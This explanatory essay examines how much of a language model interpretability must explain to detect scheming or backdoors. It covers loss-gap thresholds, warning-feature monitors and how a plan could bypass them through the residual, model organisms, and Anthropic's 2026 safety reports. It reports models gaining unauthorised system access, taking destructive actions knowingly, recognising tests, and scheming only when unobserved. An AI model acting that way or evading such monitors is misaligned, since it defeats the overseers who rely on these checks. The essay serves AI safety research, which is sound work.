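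An explanation that recovers 99.9 percent of the loss in terms people can understand would plausibly expose a model that schemes all the time, but it could miss a mechanism that almost never runs, such as a backdoor planted in training. A model that schemes all the time would probably reason about its situation on a fair share of inputs, so the explanation would have to include some of that reasoning. But if leaving out a mechanism raises the loss by 5 nats on only one token in 100,000, the explanation still recovers 99.999 percent of the loss. A guarantee would therefore require 100 percent, which nobody could test because a language model has far too many possible inputs.

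The table converts the thresholds for the example model, using the token-frequency baseline. The third column uses Greenblatt's 98 percent as GPT-3.5's level. The last two columns use the original and the re-estimated scaling constants.

| Threshold for loss recovered | Loss gap (nats) | Lead over GPT-3.5 recovered | Compute recovered, original constants | Compute recovered, new constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
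| 98% (Greenblatt, the level of GPT-3.5) | 0.11 | 0% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 99% (Greenblatt, large models) | 0.056 | 50% | 20% | 4% |
| 99.9% (Nanda, enumerative safety) | 0.0056 | 95% | 84% | 67% |
| 99.99% (one reading of "many nines") | 0.00056 | 99.5% | 98% | 96% |
| 100% on all inputs | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Replacing the example model with an explanation that meets the 99 percent threshold gives performance no better than that of a model trained with a fifth of the original's compute, and perhaps a twenty-fifth. The explanation must reach at least 99.9 percent for the replacement to match a model trained with most of the original's compute.

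These conversions apply the thresholds to a whole model. When a commenter asked why the target wasn't 100 percent, Greenblatt explained that the 99 percent referred to the loss explained "for some component in the model". Applying the threshold to a single component can be much stricter. Zeroing the MLP's output at one layer of Gemma-7B added 0.045 nats to the loss, so an explanation that recovered 99 percent of that would leave a gap of 0.00045 nats, less than a hundredth of the gap in the table. Greenblatt added that for performance on particular tasks, the right target could be much higher or much lower.

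One suggested milestone is a written explanation that recovers more than 75 percent of the training compute for a tiny part of a realistic language model, even if producing it takes a huge amount of labour. The score is the share of compute that would remain if the same method were applied to the whole model. In the example, recovering 75 percent of the compute means recovering 99.84 percent of the loss with the original constants and 99.93 percent with the new ones. The milestone is meant to show that a method works, and vouching for a model would require much more.

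### Evidence that grows with coverage

Shlegeris doubted that enumerative safety had a single threshold, and suggested that what matters is how strongly the evidence favours the model being safe as researchers explain a larger proportion of its features.

A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose a dangerous model has one dangerous mechanism, which is equally likely to be anywhere in the network. Researchers explain a fraction f of the network and recognise the mechanism with probability r if it is in the part they explain. If they find nothing, the odds that the model is safe are multiplied by:

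likelihood ratio = 1 / (1 − rf)

The table starts from a 10 percent chance that the model is dangerous and shows the chance that remains after a search finds nothing.

| Share of the network explained | Remaining risk if researchers always recognise the mechanism | Remaining risk if they recognise it 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| 99% | 0.11% | 1.2% |
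| 99.9% | 0.01% | 1.1% |

With perfect recognition, each extra nine of coverage makes the evidence about ten times stronger, and no particular percentage marks the point where a model becomes safe. More coverage soon stops helping if recognition is imperfect. Greenblatt's estimate, which resembles the last column, was that even if the field did well, its evidence would be unlikely to justify more than a tenfold update against deceptive alignment (another name for scheming). One reason is that a huge program made of understandable parts could still behave in ways nobody foresaw.

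A replacement can also recover a much larger share of the loss than the share of the network it explains. Under the theory of Michaud and colleagues, with one of the two exponents used earlier, a replacement that lacks the rarest half of a model's skills still recovers 99 percent of the loss. If the dangerous mechanism were equally likely to be any of those skills, finding nothing dangerous in the replacement would only double the odds that the model is safe. Even that may be optimistic, because a mechanism that rarely runs is more likely than average to be in the missing half.

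Dearnaley suggests in a comment that far less coverage might be enough. If at least 1 percent of a scheming model's circuits differ recognisably from those of an honest one, examining several hundred randomly chosen circuits should normally reveal the scheming. A random sample of 300 would include at least one such circuit 95 percent of the time. But researchers can't easily draw a random sample, because the circuits they manage to explain are the easiest ones. Greenblatt similarly said in the dialogue that the chance of detecting scheming depends on how researchers sample components and how many of those components would reveal it.

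### Proposals without a loss threshold

Most later proposals do not set a percentage of loss. Roger Grosse of Anthropic sketched a safety case based on interpretability, where a safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy. Its threshold is how often "features of high concern", such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan, activate in deployment. If they activated more than a handful of times, Anthropic would withdraw the model and go back to a weaker one.

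This is easier to check in daily use than a loss gap, but it assumes that the developer has found the right features. *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* asks how a developer could find them, since features of high concern should almost never activate on harmless text and the usual automated way of labelling a feature requires examples of it activating. A large loss gap makes the problem worse, because a feature of concern might be missing from the dictionary. *Anthropic Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* emphasises that Grosse's post is not an official plan, and Grosse concedes that none of its sketches fully deals with the risk of sabotage.

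By 2025, Nanda had given up on near-certainty. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he argues that highly reliable safeguards may be unattainable with any method, and that developers should combine many imperfect methods to maximise the chance of catching misalignment. Interpretability is useful in such a combination if its mistakes differ from those of the other methods. This argument does not imply a minimum for loss recovered, since even a weak signal can improve detection.

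### Whether an explanation can reach 99 percent and stay simple

A network used as its own explanation recovers 100 percent of the loss, so the thresholds are demanding only if the explanation must also be simple enough to understand. In the comments on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind and Wentworth disagreed about whether an explanation can meet both requirements.

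Wentworth thought the field was failing to look for small sets of variables that determine the rest. Shah answered that researchers were looking for them, but struggled to reach 99 percent, even for one piece of behaviour, while using only a small part of the model. Wentworth proposed that they keep studying whatever the explanation had missed until the score reached 99 percent. Shah replied that they had tried this, but with existing methods they had to include a large fraction of the model to reach 99 percent, and the explanation was no longer simple.

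Shah and Wentworth agreed that the methods of the time fell short but disagreed about why. Shah guessed that the networks themselves are messy, so better methods would not remove the problem. Wentworth expected that better methods would remove it, because current ones were "pretty primitive". Shah was not convinced that useful applications need 99 percent and so remained optimistic about interpretability, but was pessimistic about enumerative safety.

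Lucius Bushnaq raised a third possibility, that researchers describe networks in the wrong units. For example, a network could draw animals using 50 variables, such as size, furriness and tail length. An autoencoder trained on its activations might find a separate feature for each of 1,000 animals. The explanation would then be long even though the network's own procedure is short. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, replied that language models are different because they do a huge number of tasks but only about one at a time. A list of the variables for every task would be far longer than any autoencoder's dictionary, so a dictionary of rarely active features is a reasonable way to describe these models.

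Bushnaq later described a harder version of the problem in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*. Some circuits in a network might use the animals, for example to look up facts about elephants, while others use the attributes. A circuit that reads size has 1,000 small connections when described in terms of animals, and describing the network by attributes instead gives a circuit that looks up a fact about elephants 50 connections. Neither description makes both circuits simple, and a dictionary with both sets of features makes every circuit messy. Bushnaq suggested first finding the circuits by splitting up the weights, then reading the features off them.

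In the same thread, Bushnaq guessed that most autoencoders keep between 1 and 10 percent of a model's training compute, or less, and would have been quite surprised if one kept even 50 percent on any model that wasn't tiny. In the example, keeping 1 to 10 percent corresponds to recovering 96.3 to 98.5 percent of the loss, with only one layer replaced.

Parameter decomposition, which does split up the weights, gives the best evidence on the dispute so far. If token-frequency prediction had a loss of 7.5 nats on the text that Bushnaq and colleagues used, their decomposition would recover 99.8 percent of the loss with every piece switched on and 95.2 percent with only the pieces rated necessary. It would therefore pass Greenblatt's threshold only with every piece switched on, as Shah described.

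The reduced versions generate better-looking text than you would expect from these scores. Bushnaq and colleagues judged that it resembled the original model's text in most cases, so reading samples cannot replace measuring the gap.

Other results support Shah's view of existing models. Even the one-layer model studied in the Transformer Circuits Thread needed about 100 million connections to keep the loss gap to 0.01 nats. But the smaller circuits in OpenAI's weight-sparse models show that networks are messy partly because of how developers train them. Current methods look unlikely to find a simple explanation that recovers 99 percent of the loss for an existing dense model. Whether better methods could find one is still open, because the results so far don't show whether such an explanation exists.

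## What a small gap would show about safety

Suppose researchers ran an explanation of a whole language model in place of the original, and the loss rose by only 0.003 nats. In the earlier example, that explanation would recover 99.95 percent of the loss and 91 percent of the training compute, which is better than any result so far for a whole model. The model could still regularly do things that are very unlikely under the explanation.

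### Rare behaviour in an average

The loss gap is an average over tokens, so a large error on a few tokens hardly changes it. If the replacement model's penalty is d nats higher than the original's on a fraction r of tokens, then:

contribution to the gap = r × d

An error of 10 nats means the replacement gave the actual token a probability about 22,000 times lower than the original did. If the two models match everywhere else, a gap of 0.003 nats allows an error of this size on one token in 3,300. If responses are 2,000 tokens long, that could mean one such error in three out of five responses.

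| Loss gap (nats) | Room for 2-nat errors | Room for 10-nat errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 token in 20 | 1 token in 100 |
| 0.003 | 1 in 670 | 1 in 3,300 |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.00001 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

To notice a 10-nat error that happens once per million tokens, researchers would need a gap of about 0.00001 nats, which means explaining 99.9998 percent of the loss in the same example. They would also need enough text, because behaviour that is absent from the test text adds nothing to the gap, however badly the explanation would predict it. A test on 100,000 tokens has a 90 percent chance of containing no instance of the behaviour, and a 95 percent chance of at least one instance requires about 3 million tokens.

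Harmful behaviour can be much rarer than one token in a million. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. If the transcripts averaged 10,000 tokens, and a replacement model made one 10-nat error in each of the four cases, the errors would add less than a hundred-billionth of a nat to the average loss per token.

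In most of those transcripts, the model had no opportunity to break into anything. Anthropic found three of the cases in a narrower set of about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. On that text, with the same assumptions, the errors would still add only 0.00000002 nats. The fourth case was found in August, among transcripts that the first search had missed. The wider search then found all four again. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them.

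Researchers can give rare behaviour more weight in the average loss by testing on text with many opportunities for it. If every 1,000 tokens contained one opportunity and the model took 1 percent of them, 10-nat errors on those decisions would add 0.0001 nats per token to the average. But the researchers would have to know in advance which situations to include.

### What a complete explanation could miss

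If the gap were zero on every possible input, the replacement model would do exactly what the original does. If the original were a schemer, the replacement would be one too, and the people interpreting it might not notice.

*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* records Greenblatt's description of a huge but understandable program. Every variable in it could have a clear name, and changing a variable could have roughly the effect its name suggests, but the parts could still interact to produce scheming. A program with a very clean overall organisation would be an exception, but Greenblatt thought this very unlikely.

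For example, one part of such a program might estimate whether anyone will check a piece of work. Another might look for shortcuts, and a third might reject shortcuts that a reviewer would notice. Each part could be useful to an honest assistant. Together, they could make the model break rules only when nobody is checking, even though no variable is called "deceive".

Checking the combinations is a much larger job than checking the parts. The largest dictionary described earlier has 10 million features, which make about 50 trillion pairs. A computer that examined a million pairs a second would need 19 months, and checking combinations of three, as in the example above, would take far longer. Many features never occur together, so a search could skip most combinations, but only if researchers knew which ones could occur on inputs they hadn't tried.

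### A tenfold update

Suppose that before the analysis there is a 10 percent chance that a model is scheming, so the odds are 1 to 9. A clean result that is ten times as likely from an honest model as from a scheming one would provide the tenfold update that Greenblatt saw as a likely maximum. It would lower the odds to 1 to 90 and the chance of scheming to 1 in 91, or about 1.1 percent.

The same evidence leaves very different risks depending on the starting point.

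| Chance of scheming beforehand | Chance after a tenfold update | Update needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.1% | about 1,000-fold |
| 10% | 1.1% | 111-fold |
| 1% | 0.1% | 10-fold |

A tenfold update could therefore be enough for a model that already seemed very unlikely to scheme, but it would leave a substantial risk in a model that people had good reason to suspect.

If honest models always pass the analysis, passing raises the odds that a model is honest tenfold only if a scheming model would pass just one time in ten. To measure that rate, researchers need models they know are misaligned. They can train such models, called model organisms, on purpose. Even a perfect record on a few of them proves little, because a method would have to catch all of 29 independent examples before researchers could be 95 percent confident that it catches at least nine in ten.

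In an Anthropic test, a human investigator working with an automated auditing agent identified three models that were overtly trying to commit sabotage and did not flag two harmless ones. This is encouraging, but by the same 95 percent standard, catching three out of three is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 37 percent. At that rate, passing the audit would lower a 10 percent chance of sabotage only to 6.6 percent. A scheming model would also try to hide, which could make it harder to catch than these three.

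Greenblatt doubted that more model organisms would settle the matter. If their builders can use only simple methods, such as training on examples of bad behaviour, the models may be much easier to catch than one that learned to scheme on its own, so the measured detection rate could be too high. If the builders can use any method, they can train a model specifically to defeat the interpretability tools. This might defeat even tools that would have caught a model that learned to scheme on its own, so the measured rate could be too low.

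If the gap were small, a developer could deploy the replacement model instead of the original, and whatever was in the unexplained part would no longer run, even if nobody had recognised it. Any dangerous interactions among the explained parts would remain. A trained replacement can also carry information that its labels leave out, for instance in the exact strengths of its features, so deploying it wouldn't remove everything that people don't understand.

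### Vouching with a partial explanation

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, guessed in a comment on the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* that most people in the field don't rely on explaining nearly all of a model's performance. Rohin Shah also doubted that useful applications need to explain 99 percent of it. So the disagreement is about what a partial explanation can establish. Greenblatt had listed several possibilities in the dialogue and raised an objection to each.

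One hope is to explain more than 98 percent of what the safety-relevant components do without having to understand the rest of the model. Greenblatt thought this would be very hard. For example, a component that seems to respond to "nobody is watching" gets its input from earlier layers, so researchers have to understand those layers to know when it will respond.

Another hope is to rule out particular kinds of bad behaviour without understanding most of the model. Reading a model's written reasoning can already rule out a good deal of problematic thinking, although nobody knows how the model produced that reasoning. Perhaps researchers could look through a dictionary's features in the same way. Greenblatt saw no particular reason why the dangerous part should be in the features rather than in the residual, but he wanted people to test the approach.

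The dialogue suggests a test in which one team trains a model to adopt a sad tone whenever a text contains incorrect code, and another team tries to discover the trigger from the model's internals. Success would show that the tools can find a hidden rule. To show that the tools can also rule one out, the second team would have to examine models with and without hidden rules and correctly identify which have one. The models would have to be hard to tell apart by ordinary questioning, because otherwise examining their internals would add nothing.

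Habryka, who moderated the dialogue, suggested a more modest use. If someone asks a model an innocuous question and its features for murder and deception become active, that is a warning, even if the method would miss most deception. One participant replied that a probe would do this better. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect one thing, and it needs no dictionary. Another participant would have trusted a dictionary feature somewhat more than a probe, but expected deception to be split among many smaller and subtler features.

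Marks described a case where a probe might not be enough. Suppose a model has one feature for "this is true" and another for "humans believe this", and the two match on every example that people can label. A probe trained on those examples could learn either one. Someone with a rough understanding of the features could accept a statement only if every truth-like feature indicates that it is true. They could also discard any feature that takes input from social-reasoning features, since it probably tracks what people believe.

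Marks pointed to an experiment on an image model that had to classify pictures in which misleading details usually accompanied the right answer. Researchers worked out roughly which attention heads dealt with texture, colour and location, then removed the ones most likely to pick up the misleading details. The model then classified the pictures as intended, without better training labels.

Greenblatt thought the proposal was reasonable and might reduce the danger substantially, but suspected that the picture task was easy enough to do even with much of the model removed. A language model might have 30,000 features that all look somewhat like truth, with no clear cutoff. Requiring all of them to accept a statement would then be useless. If each feature independently rejected 1 percent of true statements, requiring ten features to accept a statement would rule out about 10 percent of true statements,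 and requiring 100 would rule out 63 percent.

Greenblatt also asked where the advantage over a probe would come from, since researchers can examine a probe's connections too. More generally, if people understand little of what a model learned in training, a set of features can look satisfactory while almost anything is hidden in the residual. A partial explanation can improve a classifier without answering this objection, because the classifier only has to work on the cases people use it for.

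### Interpretability as one layer of defence

The loss gap matters less if developers combine several imperfect methods, an approach Nanda came to prefer. A probe that takes little compute could run on everything a model does and pass suspicious cases to a slower, more accurate check. The probe would only have to catch some of what the other checks miss.

Suppose a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning misses 20 percent of sabotage attempts, and a probe on its activations misses 50 percent. If their mistakes are independent, 10 percent of attempts get past both. If the probe misses every attempt that the monitor misses, 20 percent still get past both. Developers therefore need to know whether the two methods fail on the same cases, which they can't learn from an average loss.

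Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, explains how the Google DeepMind team changed its work to fit this view. The team had spent the first half of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders on measures such as how well they reconstruct a model's activations, and Nanda thought it had learned little. It learned more by testing what autoencoders were useful for. They were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but worse than simple probes and steering at detecting or changing a concept that researchers could already name. (To steer a model is to add or subtract a direction in its activations while it runs.)

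The team now picks a safety goal, then a task on current models that should track progress towards it. Nanda's favourite example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model showed no misalignment but had realised it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers took the activations on a prompt about being in a test, subtracted those on a prompt about talking to a real user, and used the difference to steer the model away from thinking it was being tested. They could then try to measure its alignment again.

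Suppressing one model's awareness of tests took one pair of prompts and no explanation of the rest of the model, which shows that internal evidence can be useful at any loss gap. But researchers already knew what they were looking for. Success on such a task is weak evidence about dangers that nobody has named, which were the reason for wanting a complete explanation. Success on a proxy task also may not carry over to the real goal. The same method might not work on a later model that represents tests differently.

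### Warning features in a safety case

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Other industries with dangerous machinery have since adopted them. Roger Grosse's 2024 sketch for Anthropic, which limits how often alarming features may activate, is the most detailed attempt to build a safety case on interpretability.

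*Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* outlines how a safety case based on interpretability would work. (ASL-4 is a level on Anthropic's scale of dangerous capabilities.) Researchers would train sparse autoencoders or something similar, look for features that signal deception, harmful plans or harmful intent, and monitor those features while the model is in use. They would also steer the model toward treating a test as real use, and check whether its behavior changes. One team would build deliberately misaligned models, and another would try to detect them with the same tools.

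The argument depends on the strong claim that the model can't sabotage the company or undermine its oversight without activating a warning feature, which would trigger a detailed review. To support this claim, researchers would switch off a candidate feature in the misaligned models. If the sabotage stopped, the feature was necessary for it, at least in those models.

The residual could break this link because the monitor doesn't replace anything. The original model keeps running, and at every monitored point its activations are:

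activation = sum of dictionary features + residual

The monitor reads only the features, while the later layers read the whole activation. If the dictionary has no feature for a certain kind of plan, the plan can pass through the residual and affect what the model does without raising an alarm.

Ordinary training puts little pressure on an autoencoder to learn a feature that is rarely active. Training reduces the average squared error, and a direction that is active on one token in a million accounts for at most about a millionth of the total, even if it is as large as a typical activation. Learning it would therefore barely reduce the error, and would use up one of a limited number of features. Researchers can add examples of harmful behaviour to the training text, but then the autoencoder learns the kinds of harm they thought to include.

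Even when a warning feature exists, it might carry only part of the signal, with the rest in the residual, and so stay below the level that triggers a review. A model might also carry out sabotage through other features that nobody has labelled as dangerous. Switching off the warning feature in one misaligned model would not reveal this second route if only a different model uses it.

The loss gap must be extremely small to rule out a missing feature. The smallest gap in the whole-model decomposition described earlier was 0.01 nats per token, with every piece switched on. A gap of that size could come from 1,000 missing mechanisms that each cause one 10-nat error per million tokens.

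Researchers could test this more directly by running the misaligned models with the residual removed. If a model still committed sabotage, the features would contain enough of the plan for a monitor to detect it in principle. If the sabotage stopped, the residual might contain something essential to it, although removing the residual might also have damaged the model. Researchers could then restore the residual and switch off all the warning features. If the sabotage continued, the model would be carrying it out through computation that the monitor can't detect.

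*Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* acknowledges that model organisms may not resemble models that become misaligned naturally, so even good results on both tests would leave some doubt. It also says a warning feature may not separate harmful situations from innocent ones. For example, a feature for harmful plans could activate while the model helps a novelist plot a murder. Anthropic could ignore the feature whenever features for fiction were also active, but then a model that framed a real plan as a story might escape review.

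The monitor could still be useful if the link were imperfect. If warning features activated in 80 percent of attempts, and the company stopped each of those attempts in time, the risk would fall fivefold. The monitor would then be a good layer of defence, but it wouldn't support the claim that sabotage without an alarm is impossible.

Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that AI safety cases tend to argue that a model is safe because its developer found no problem once it was ready to deploy. When engineers judge whether an aircraft is safe, they rely on decisions made throughout its design to reduce the chance of a crash, as well as on test results. By that standard, a small loss gap would be one late test result, and a developer would still have to show that it had trained the model in a way that made scheming unlikely.

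### Internal evidence in Anthropic's 2026 reports

Finding most problems is an easier goal than vouching for a model. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was aiming for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He hoped for something like a medical scan that would reveal tendencies to lie or seek power, and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). He said he would bet strongly on reaching that point within five to ten years, but worried that powerful AI might arrive first.

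A scan that detected 60 percent of problems would arguably meet the 2027 goal. If it caught 60 percent of scheming models and never flagged honest ones, a clean result would lower a 10 percent chance of scheming to 4.3 percent. But it might catch a smaller share of scheming models, because most of the problems it detects could be common ones, and scheming may be among the hardest to see. Amodei also acknowledged that researchers had mapped little of what a model contains. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

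In its 2026 reports, Anthropic uses internal evidence mainly to find problems. The system card (a developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April, includes a long alignment assessment. *Section 4a*, a digest of that assessment, describes internal signs of rule-breaking, concealment and manipulation while the model was doing things it shouldn't. These signs regularly appeared even when the model's written reasoning didn't mention or suggest them. Anthropic also introduced a 24-hour period of alignment testing before its staff could use the model in agentic tools, and the review team included interpretability researchers.

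In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This evidence is useful because it makes an innocent mistake less likely, and obtaining it didn't require a small loss gap.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 uses evidence from inside the model to judge how far to trust other tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally represented the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43 percent of transcripts,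 compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

A model that often recognises tests may behave better in them than in ordinary use, so the 43 percent figure weakens the behavioural evidence that it is safe. cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Steering of the kind used on Claude Sonnet 4.5 could help provide one. Low scores are also less informative than high ones, because a score of 1 means only that the tools showed no sign of the state, which could still be present in a part of the model that they don't read.

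Anthropic combines internal evidence with many other kinds of evidence when it judges that a model is safe enough. It published its first full report on the risk of sabotage in October 2025, and Bowman (2025) recalls in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the work took six months and information from hundreds of people. The report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied on monitoring, security controls and audits that looked for dangerous goals.

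Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims, none of which is about how much of a model anyone can explain. One is that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The evidence for this includes experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, and the alignment assessment. For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, the report makes the weaker claim that the expected harm is low. It acknowledges that such misalignment may be harder to find than Anthropic expects, and that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

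In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. On 1 September, it explained that incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the estimate at low. A few incidents were enough to change the company's judgement, although events this rare would not have visibly changed an average loss.

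Outside reviewers have had limited means of checking these judgements. METR, which evaluates frontier models, reviewed the 2025 report and thought that Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not expose, though it considered this unlikely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the report, so they could not examine the model's internals. They expect future reviews to have different terms.
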